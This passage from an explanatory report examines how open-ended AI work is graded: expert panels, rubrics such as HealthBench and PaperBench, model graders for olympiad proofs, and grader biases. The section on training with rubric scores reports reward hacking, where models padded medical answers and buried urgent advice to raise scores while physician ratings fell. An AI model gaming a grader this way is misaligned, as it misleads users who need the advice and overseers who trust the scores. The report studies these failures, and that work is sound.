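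Averaging can also hide disagreement between referees. If one gives a proof 1 and another gives it 0, the average is 0.5 and the proof counts as correct. It is also hard to measure progress by comparing the June and October totals, because the problems and scoring were different.

### Would a client accept the work?

Unlike a proof, which is either valid or not even if referees struggle to decide, a logo or a floor plan has no correct answer. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) therefore ask whether a reasonable client would accept the work. They collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly as freelancers, in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

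Evaluators see the client's brief, the input files, the professional's work and the AI agent's work. They give the agent's work one of three grades:

1. It is worse than the professional's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's, and the client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for grade 2 and is better overall than the professional's.

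Three people evaluate each piece independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects with a grade of 2 or 3. The comparison isn't blind, because evaluators use the professional's work as the reference.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a piece of work passed, but high agreement was easy to reach because almost all the work failed. The best agent at launch, in October 2025, passed only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Many failures were also obvious, as about 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete and 18% had problems such as corrupted files.

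Agreement was lower when evaluators made the harder judgement of comparing two agents' work. They could choose either agent or a tie, and they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In most disagreements, one evaluator chose a winner and the other chose a tie. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time.

Agents now pass far more often. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a pass rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, though it used stronger agent software as well as newer models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

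The original agreement rate may not apply to these results. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents produced more complex work. Two evaluators who each passed 41.3% of the work at random would agree only about 52% of the time, so we would learn much more about the evaluators from a new measurement than from the first one.

### Blind comparisons of professional work

For OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the same occupation ranked two or more pieces of work, including one by a professional, without being told which was which. Some models were still recognisable by their style, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

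Claude Opus 4.1 did best on GDPval, with 47.6% of its work rated at least as good as the professional's. The best score on the Remote Labor Index that month was 2.5%. Both benchmarks compare models with professionals, but GDPval's tasks are shorter and include all the necessary context.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value H: 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is:

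Agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Experts' agreement with each other averaged 70.8% on a measure that gives a pair of graders 1 if both prefer the model, 0.5 if one prefers the model and the other declares a tie, and 0 if they have opposite preferences. Choosing winners by coin toss would have produced an average of 50%.

An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, excluding 12 tasks it couldn't grade reliably, such as some that required internet access. The experts' agreement with each other and with the grader was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Grading gets harder as models improve, as it does on the Remote Labor Index.

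### What disagreement does to a score

Disagreement between experts limits how well any other grader can agree with them. If two experts pass a piece of work and a third fails it, an automatic grader can match at most two of the three.

A grader can agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other. When two of three experts agree and the third differs, only one of the three pairs agrees (33%), but a grader that sides with the majority matches two of the three experts (67%). With two or three experts per item, the highest agreement a grader can reach is halfway between the experts' agreement with each other and 100%. This also holds for GDPval's scale, which allows ties, so the limit there is about 85%. GDPval's automatic grader was only 5 points below the experts' agreement with each other, but about 20 points below this limit.

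Experts may disagree because one of them has made a mistake. If three graders are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting helps much less if the graders tend to make the same mistakes.

Experts may also disagree because they have different standards, and then a vote only shows which standard is more common on the panel. GDPval's experts judged style and layout as well as accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 was particularly strong on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so a panel that cared less about appearance might have ranked them differently.

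Written reasons help to distinguish oversights from differences in standards. A grader who overlooked a wrong total in a spreadsheet will probably change the verdict when someone points it out, but a grader who considers layout more important probably won't. Scoring each standard separately, as in First Proof's third batch, can also show which one the graders disagree about.

### The cost of expert time

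The published figures allow rough estimates of how much expert time each benchmark needs to grade one AI system:

| Benchmark | Grading | Expert time for one system |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects, three evaluators each, 11.4 minutes per evaluation | About 137 hours |
| First Proof, second batch | Ten proofs, two or three referees each | About 15 working days |
| GDPval | 220 tasks, nine comparisons each, over an hour per comparison | About 2,000 hours |

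The First Proof estimate spreads 30 referees' two days of work over 39 solutions, which gives about a day and a half of one referee's time per solution. The GDPval estimate assumes that experts made each comparison separately, and it comes to almost a full working year for one model. For this reason OpenAI also offers the automatic grader, although it still recommends human experts.

Judging work can take much more effort than producing it. ChatGPT's ten answers in June cost $117 to produce, and grading them took about three weeks of specialists' time. First Proof gave its referees modest research funding, but Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading AI solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

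Very few people may be able to grade the hardest work. The organisers needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each problem. One referee wrote that only a limited number of experts could understand ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10. Refereeing the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October would take about 1,100 working days at a day and a half each, and probably more, since many are likely to exceed First Proof's 12-page limit.

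In a small field, the best-qualified referee may also have a personal interest in the work. One referee on Problem 2 was shocked that a solution hadn't cited the referee's own paper. That paper was by Schwartz, who had set the problem, so Schwartz was evidently the referee.

The limits of grading also affect which tasks a benchmark includes. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their web platform, and search-engine optimisation because its results take time to appear. The automation rate therefore doesn't cover either kind of work.

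## Can a rubric make open-ended work gradable?

Expert grading is slow partly because someone has to judge each piece of work as a whole. A rubric replaces that one hard judgement with many small ones, each about a single criterion. A model can often make these smaller judgements, so experts can write the criteria once instead of reading every answer.

The usual formula, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives it, is like weighted requirement coverage, but with negative weights for mistakes:

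Score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the criterion applies to the work and 0 if it doesn't. A negative result counts as zero.

Suppose a 58-year-old tells a model about an hour of heavy pressure in the chest and asks what could be causing it. A rubric for the reply might have five criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Long reply | Short reply |
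|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +6 | No | Yes |
| Names a heart attack as a possible cause | +5 | Yes | No |
| Names other possible causes, such as acid reflux | +5 | Yes | No |
| Asks about other symptoms, such as breathlessness | +4 | Yes | No |
| Says that the pain is probably harmless | −4 | No | No |
| **Score** | | **14/20 = 70%** | **6/20 = 30%** |

The long reply scores 70% without telling the user to call an ambulance, while a reply that gives only that advice scores 30%. If the long reply also said that the pain was probably harmless, it would still score 50%. The ambulance criterion already has the largest weight, but it would have to be worth more than 14 points, the total for the other positive criteria, for the short reply to score higher than the original long one.

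Other formulas don't necessarily solve this. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to answers that meet fewer than 10 of them. A similar minimum wouldn't rule out the long reply, which meets three of the four positive criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that awards points for each mistake avoided. With that formula, the long reply would get 75%, the short one 42%, and even a blank reply 17%.

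### HealthBench: criteria for each conversation

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, has 5,000 medical conversations. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The model replies to the user's last message, and GPT-4.1 checks the reply against each criterion. The criteria cover, for example, which facts to include and whether to avoid jargon (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

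To validate the grader, OpenAI compared its verdicts with 60,896 physician judgements. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it over the "met" and "not met" verdicts. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them that often but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 of the graded responses and got 0.707.

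The check covered only 34 criteria, each shared by many conversations. Most of the criteria behind a score are specific to one conversation, including 85% of those that *Does the Citation Matter?* applied to Google's AI-written search summaries. The validation is therefore weaker evidence about most of the rubric than the number of judgements suggests.

Even with the task split into small judgements, physicians gave conflicting verdicts in 22.5% of cases, usually with only two physicians per case. GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that differences in how lenient the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in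 the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement but explained only about 3% of the variation, so clearer conversations would help only a little. Real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

In OpenAI's own earlier figures, GPT-4o scored 32.0% and o3 59.8%. On the shared criteria alone, all seven models in the comparison scored between 82.6% and 92.8%, so the conversation-specific criteria are much harder to meet. By 2026, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B scored 31.4%, close to GPT-4o's result, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which used a different grader. Evaluations of leading models now also penalise long answers, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the older ones.

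### PaperBench: a tree of requirements

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used far more criteria for far fewer tasks. An AI agent has to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper by writing all the code itself, without seeing the paper's own code or the rubric. The benchmark has 20 papers and 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, an average of about 416 per paper. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors.

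Each rubric is a tree. The top item requires the agent to have reproduced the paper's main contributions, and the branches divide this into smaller requirements until each is small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The score of each item above the lowest level is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

Each item's weight is relative only to those of its neighbours, so a detail of a side result can count for more than a detail of the main result. Suppose the main result has a weight of 3 and the side result has a weight of 1. If the main result divides into ten equal criteria, each is worth 3/4 × 1/10 = 7.5% of the score. If the side result divides into only two, each is worth 1/4 × 1/2 = 12.5%.

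The criteria at the ends of the branches cover whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. The first two give credit for partial progress, which makes a large difference to the score. OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on the full benchmark but 43.4% on a version that grades only the written code.

To validate the model grader, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 against these grades, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. Grading with o3-mini cost about $66 per attempt, while a human expert could need tens of hours.

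The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people who had or were studying for a machine-learning PhD averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. These results date from April 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents could do in 2026.

### Would someone else write the same list?

An answer can earn points only for merits listed in the rubric. There is little evidence on whether human experts would independently choose the same criteria, but Starace and colleagues found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the quality they wanted.

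In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), models that each built their own rubric gave scores that were only weakly correlated, at about 0.24. With a shared rubric structure, the correlation rose to about 0.62. So when graders who use the same rubric agree, part of their agreement comes from the rubric, and graders with a different rubric might have reached other verdicts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubric wording made model graders agree more with each other but not with people.

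Models can generate most of the criteria that experts want, but they have trouble selecting them. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) tested this on four professional due-diligence tasks, which involve investigating a business before a deal. The pools of model-written criteria included 87.6% of those in rubrics by senior professionals. The top 60 criteria from an automatic ranking that didn't use the professionals' rubrics covered only 34.9%. A list of 60 was long enough, because a ranking that did use those rubrics covered the full 87.6%. An answer graded on the automatic selection would get no credit for meeting about two thirds of the professionals' criteria. Four tasks are too few to estimate how often this happens in other fields.

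A rubric can also let bad work through. In one example from *RubricArmor* (2026), a missing criterion leaves a factual error unchecked. In another, a vague criterion lets an incorrect answer pass.

### Do rankings survive a change of weights?

The weights given to a rubric's criteria are often a matter of opinion. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians set weights without explaining why one criterion mattered more than another. Giving every criterion the same weight avoids that choice but can produce absurd results. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), an answer that gets the capital of France wrong scores higher than a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

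An evaluator can calculate when a change of weights would reverse a ranking. Suppose system A scores 80% on one criterion and 60% on everything else, while system B scores 60% and 70%. If the criterion has a share w of the total weight, A leads by 20w − 10(1 − w) percentage points, so the ranking reverses when w falls below one third.

*ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, compared a specialised method with a direct one under 12 sets of rubric weights. Some of its conclusions were robust, but at least one depended on the weights. By default, the rubric gives 25 of 100 points to how easily someone can edit the result. For GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, the specialised method stayed ahead until editability made up nearly half the score. For MiniMax-M3, the two methods were almost exactly tied at the default weight, so a small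 change would have made either one the winner.

Experts may also give the largest weights to the wrong criteria. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 60 expert-written rubrics, half of them from GDPval. A five-member panel, with GPT-5.5 as every member, voted on whether each criterion was essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could compare the votes with the weights, the essential criteria tended to have smaller weights than the others. This shows a disagreement between the experts and a model, and the experts may have been right.

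In the same study, an answer that failed only the least-weighted essential criterion would still earn 95% of the points on average. This can happen even with sensible weights, since each criterion in a rubric of 20 equally weighted criteria is worth only 5%.

### Training on rubric scores

Developers also use rubrics for reinforcement learning on tasks that have no exact checker. A model grades the output against the rubric, and its score replaces the result a program would give.

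Training a model on rubric scores can improve its work. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes training Qwen3-4B, another small model, separately in several fields. Training on writing rubrics raised its score on a general writing benchmark from 49.2 to 64.6, and on a creative-writing benchmark from 27.9 to 35.0. Two model judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's writing in at most 1.4% of comparisons. Training on science rubrics raised its score on GPQA Diamond from 41.1 to 44.7. GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, so that gain doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. For writing, training the model to imitate example answers worked about as well as training on rubrics, so rubric scores weren't essential to the gains.

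In medicine, the same method made the answers worse. The model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the shared physician criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text. Both rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model.

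The researchers looked for the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the training score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. The model could therefore gain more by naming extra items than it lost by leaving out the most important advice, as in the chest-pain example.

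Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal with a different small model and a fairly accurate grader. Three leading models judging medical answers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. As models, the judges may have their own preferences about length, but that wouldn't easily explain the lower ratings for accuracy.

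The two studies emphasise different causes. Mahmoud and colleagues point to what the rubrics leave out. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or avoiding something unwanted. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up points, which lets an answer make up for failing an important criterion by meeting easy ones. To test this, the study kept the wording of the medical criteria but grouped them, giving points for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss on the physician criteria. Adding up points therefore caused part of the loss, and missing criteria could account for some of the rest.

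Grouping criteria can also deny credit for good advice. If the chest-pain rubric required an answer to name a heart attack and tell the user to call an ambulance before it earned points for either, the long reply would fall from 70% to 45%. But the short reply would fall from 30% to zero, because it gives the right advice without naming the cause. A model trained with the researchers' full method, which also cancels a group's points for specified failures such as delaying urgent care, scored 36.8 on the physician criteria. That was better than with ordinary rubric training but still well below the untrained model.

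### What a rubric captures and what it misses

Rubrics work best for things experts can name in advance, such as facts an answer should include, steps it should take and errors they have seen before. Nobody can list every way an answer might become misleading or irrelevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that adding an unnecessary high-risk medical test to answers barely changed the training score, because no criterion ruled it out.

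Including originality in a rubric doesn't ensure that graders can measure it. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three Korean literature and language majors score 24 essays by models and six by students on 16 criteria. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more out of 100, but 44.7% of that lead came from spelling and a suitable tone. The students' essays ranked first or tied for first on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing, but the graders agreed only weakly on those criteria. Six student essays are too few for a general comparison of students and models, but the total score depended heavily on mechanical correctness.

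Coherence is also hard to divide into separate points. An answer can contain every required fact and still make the one the reader needs hard to find, or contradict itself between paragraphs. Some researchers therefore combine the list with an overall judgement. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality got worse in training as the total rubric score rose. They used overall preferences between answers to find aspects the rubric had missed. In the medical experiment, having the grader read the whole checklist and give a single score recovered nearly 40% of the loss on the physician criteria, slightly more than grouping the same criteria did.

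## Can a language model grade what no program can check?

A rubric gives a model grader narrow questions to answer. To reach an overall verdict without a rubric, the model has to determine what matters in the work, as a human expert does.

### Scores, comparisons and references

In the simplest form of model grading, a model reads one piece of work and gives it a score. This takes little compute and puts every piece on the same scale, but it often fails to separate pieces of similar quality. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard model grader gave tied scores to 27% of pairs of attempts at the same coding task.

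A grader can instead compare two attempts and pick the better one. This doesn't show whether either attempt is good enough, and the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 190 for 20 attempts. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by arranging the attempts in a ring, comparing neighbours, and then comparing every attempt with only the few that did best. Using the top three, this takes 74 comparisons for 20 attempts.

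The evaluator can also give the model a reference. If the reference is a short final answer, grading is close to answer matching, except that a model can recognise the same answer in a different notation. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VerifyBench* on about 4,000 questions in mathematics and science. The best specially trained grader judged 91% of answers correctly, compared with 85% for the best general model. But the specially trained grader accepted only 85% of the correct answers, while one general model accepted 94%.

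For a proof, the reference is a full solution, often with a marking scheme that divides a problem's points among the steps of its proof. Without either, the grader has to work out what a correct proof needs before it can judge one.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

When marks run from 0 to 7, a grader that is one point off has done much better than one that is six points off. Quadratic weighted kappa takes this into account:

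κ = 1 − (sum of wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (sum of wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of pieces to which the first grader gave mark i and the second gave mark j. Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect if we shuffled each grader's marks at random. N is the number of possible marks. Because the weight w is a square, a difference of three points counts nine times as much as a difference of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

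Suppose an expert and two model graders mark four proofs:

| Proof | Expert | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The squared differences between the expert and Grader A are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. If we pair each of the expert's four marks with each of Grader A's, the squared differences average 14. The (N − 1)² cancels, so kappa is 1 − 0.5/14, or 0.96. For Grader B the two averages are 11.25 and 15.5, so kappa is 0.27.

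Grader B's marks have an ordinary correlation of 0.95 with the expert's, but its kappa is low because it marks the weak proofs far too high. A grader that gave every proof 7 would have a kappa of 0.

### Marking olympiad proofs

Mathematical olympiads are a useful test of model graders because each problem requires a full proof and has a detailed marking scheme. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, found that models that did well on final answers failed at writing full proofs. Automatic graders gave those proofs inflated marks. Models have since become much better at writing proofs. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra alone could solve seven of the ten research problems in First Proof's third batch, but human referees still had to judge its answers.

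Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested whether graders have improved too. They made 48 solutions to the six 2025 USAMO problems by taking correct solutions, choosing a target mark for each, and planting errors that would lower the score to that mark. Of the 71 errors, 27 were logical gaps and 18 were misapplied theorems. Two annotators then marked the solutions independently. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

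None of the 20 models in the study matched that. The table shows six of them, each with the average of 16 gradings rounded to a whole mark. "Bias" is how far the model's marks were above or below the human marks, on average.

| Grader | Kappa with reference and marking scheme | Bias | Kappa without either | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | +0.44 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
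| GPT-5 | 0.59 | +0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.43 | +1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | +1.92 | 0.43 | −0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.81 |

The best kappa, 0.69, looks close to the human figure and is just below the 0.70 that one guideline for automated scoring in education treats as acceptable. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 1.25 points away from the human mark on average, about twice the 0.62 points between the two annotators.

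The reference solution and marking scheme greatly helped the strongest graders but made some weaker ones worse. Ospanov and colleagues found that small models often couldn't follow the solution, and that the marking scheme encouraged them to award most of the points on each line. GPT-4o gave three points too many on average, so the inflation that *Proof or Bluff?* reported persists among weaker models.

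The test may be easier than real grading because each solution is a damaged copy of the reference, so a grader can look for places where the two differ. In real grading, a contestant or a model may use a completely different method, and then the reference helps much less. The study also didn't include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, which might do better.

### Making the model defend every mark

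Ospanov and colleagues tried to get better marks out of the same models. They suspected that a model finds it easier to judge whether a proposed mark is fair than to come up with one. In their method, MABGrader, the model first writes a justification for each mark from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as a judge and rates the fairness of one mark at a time from 1 to 5, which the software converts to a scale from 0 to 1. In each round, the software picks the mark with the highest value of:

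average rating + c√(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the round number, n is how many times the model has already rated that mark, and c is 0.25. The second term is a bonus for marks with few ratings, so the method doesn't drop a mark after one unlucky result. The method is a solution to the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts.

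The researchers allowed 16 rounds and used the first eight to rate each mark once. In round 9 all the bonuses are equal, so the mark with the best rating gets a second one. In round 10 that mark's bonus is 0.38 and the others' is 0.54, so another mark gets the next rating if its average is within about 0.16 of the leader's. The remaining ratings therefore go to the marks that are still in contention.

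With 16 votes per proof, MABGrader improved kappa by an average of 26.4% over ProofGrader, an earlier method, but the gains varied widely across the four models. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.63, Qwen3.5-27B from 0.41 to 0.57, and Kimi K2.5 from 0.27 to 0.35. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four, stayed at 0.66. The method brought the weaker graders closer to the best one but didn't bring any of them up to the human level. It also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't grade a proof of a new theorem.

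### Judging research proposals

Research proposals have no marking scheme, and experts may not agree on what makes a good one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three proposals for each of 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each prompt.

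At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is about chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared the revised scores with those of researchers from other discussions. Overall agreement was no better, at 49%, but it rose from 59% to 68% for judgements that researchers reported making with strong confidence. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 23% the two had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise.

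The benchmark keeps only the clearest cases, pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence in both scores. This leaves 92 pairs, on which other researchers agree with the label an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the label on 60%. With so few pairs, a model that guessed could easily score between 40% and 60%, and every other model was in that range.

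Part of the problem was that the models paid too much attention to the prompt. The instructions told both the models and the human researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the prompt. When two proposals responded to the same prompt, 42% of the models' explanations still relied mainly on this criterion. Removing the prompt improved accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs.

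A reader of the LessWrong post of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this for the people, who had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. The labels are therefore quick expert preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. A model could disagree with a label and be right, although it is hard to see why that would bring most models so close to 50%.

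AI systems have done much better at safety research when they could measure their progress. In the same month, Anthropic reported on AI agents that worked on ten alignment failures (kinds of unwanted model behaviour) for which benchmarks already existed. Anthropic said each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used the benchmark score to decide what to try next. The agents didn't need to be good at judging proposals in advance, because they could try an idea and see whether the score improved. Anthropic called the results early positive signals, but warned that the benchmarks are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

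### Known biases

Factors unrelated to quality can change a model grader's judgments. The easiest to detect is the order in which the options appear. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the models' stated probability of preferring one of them changed by up to 25 percentage points. An evaluator can show each pair in both orders and average the results, as they did. But the models most sensitive to order still tended to do worse after averaging, so the sensitivity may be a sign that a model has no firm basis for its choice.

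Another bias is toward longer answers, which can look more thorough. The effect of length depends on what the grader is supposed to reward. In the medical experiment in the previous section, training on rubric scores made answers four times as long, yet two model graders that didn't see the rubric preferred the shorter original answers.

A model may also favour text that resembles its own. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found this preference. Ospanov and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write some additional flawed proofs, so they left it out of their tests of graders to avoid this bias. TASTE partly avoids the problem because a single model wrote all the proposals, so the two in each pair have a similar style.

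A good explanation of a wrong answer can also mislead graders. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had three small models from different companies grade answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with and without the explanations. They scored each answering model by how often the graders judged its answers correctly, giving equal weight to right and wrong answers and to cases that were easy and hard to judge without an explanation. The models that answered most accurately tended to score lowest, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to detect.

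Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect within a single model, Tulu 3.1, as its training progressed. Graders first saw only the model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems, and accepted some that were wrong. Once they read the explanations, they rejected 71.7% of these wrong answers from the model after one stage of training, but only 60.2% after the next stage, which trained it on preferences between answers. That training may have made the explanations more fluent and removed clues to the mistakes.

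People had trouble with the explanations too. In a test with 19 undergraduates, accuracy was 83.6% without explanations and 80.9% with them. This difference is too small to show that the explanations lowered accuracy, but they evidently didn't help much.

### Why voting leaves some errors in place

Asking an unreliable grader several times and taking a vote works well only when the errors are mostly independent, and the same is true of a vote among human experts.

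Suppose that three graders are each wrong on 10% of proofs, that 5% of the proofs contain a mistake that fools all three, and that their other errors are independent. The majority is then wrong on about 5.8% of the proofs, compared with 2.8% if all the errors were independent. With a thousand such graders, the majority would still be wrong on 5%.

In the olympiad study, repeated votes from one model helped little. When the model had the marking scheme, taking the most common of 16 marks raised kappa by about 5% compared with a single grading. GPT-4o didn't improve at all because it made the same error each time, giving marks 3.06 points too high whether it graded once or 16 times. The researchers had set the models to give nearly the same output each time, which limits what voting can do, but more varied output wouldn't necessarily correct a tendency to mark too high.

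Errors that the grader shares with the model it is grading are harder to remove. A model that misapplies a theorem in a proof may make the same mistake when it grades the proof, and so accept the faulty step. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, passed 26% of its own faulty specifications. Using graders from different companies should help if they make different mistakes. But Zhu and colleagues used graders from three companies, and on average all of them were worse at judging wrong answers from stronger models.

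### Checking one step at a time

A grader might catch more errors if it judged each step of an argument separately. Kohli and colleagues tested this on 40 real cases in children's urology. A small model recommended what the doctor should do next and explained its reasoning. Two physicians labelled the 305 steps in its explanations, and the researchers counted a step as faulty if it was wrong, inconclusive or only partly true.

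When model graders judged the steps directly, they missed most of the faulty ones, catching between 4% and 43% depending on the grader. The same graders caught between 22% and 86% on olympiad mathematics. In one medical case, the explanation correctly described the patient's findings but recommended reassurance and no further scans, while the physician wanted further tests and possibly surgery. Each observation sounded reasonable, which may be why direct graders so often miss errors in this kind of reasoning.

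Kohli and colleagues then tried a method that gave the models a narrower task and needed no reference answer. For each step, the model only labeled sets of earlier steps as supporting it, contradicting it or doing neither. A program combined these labels. It accepted a step if at least one set of earlier steps supported it and every step in that set was also supported, all the way back to the facts of the case.

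| Model | Good steps accepted, direct | Faulty steps caught, direct | Good steps accepted, by support | Faulty steps caught, by support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 21% | 53% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98% | 10% | 56% | 59% |
| Gemma 4 | 99% | 23% | 52% | 61% |
| Qwen3-30B | 96% | 4% | 59% | 51% |

The new method caught far more faulty steps but also rejected nearly half of the good ones. Kohli and colleagues use a combined score that heavily penalises a grader for being bad at either catching faulty steps or accepting good ones, and all four models improved on it. The plain average of the two rates, which would be 50% for random guessing, rose for only two models, from 54% to 57% and from 50% to 55%. It stayed at 58% for GPT-OSS-120B and fell from 61% to 56% for Gemma 4. So for these two stronger models, the method mostly made the grader stricter without making it better at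 telling good steps from faulty ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging the steps directly, averaged 65%.

The method also doesn't check facts, so later steps can pass if they follow from a false early step. The method's main advantage is that a physician can see which claims the explanation doesn't support and start the review there.

### Training graders and spending more on each verdict

Training a model specifically to grade proofs has produced clearer gains. Ospanov and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 200 flawed solutions, each designed to deserve a particular mark. The model then criticised and revised each draft until the errors seemed to fit the mark. Experts who checked a sample of 50 agreed well with the intended marks (kappa = 0.78).

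The researchers then trained two models on these solutions. When given a reference and marking scheme, Qwen3.5-9B went from almost no agreement with the correct marks (0.02) to 0.35, and Qwen3.5-27B from 0.36 to 0.47. Without the reference and scheme, neither model got above 0.07. The training taught the models to apply a marking scheme more fairly, but apparently not to find errors on their own. Some of the training solutions were also for the 2025 USAMO problems, so the models may partly have learned those problems.

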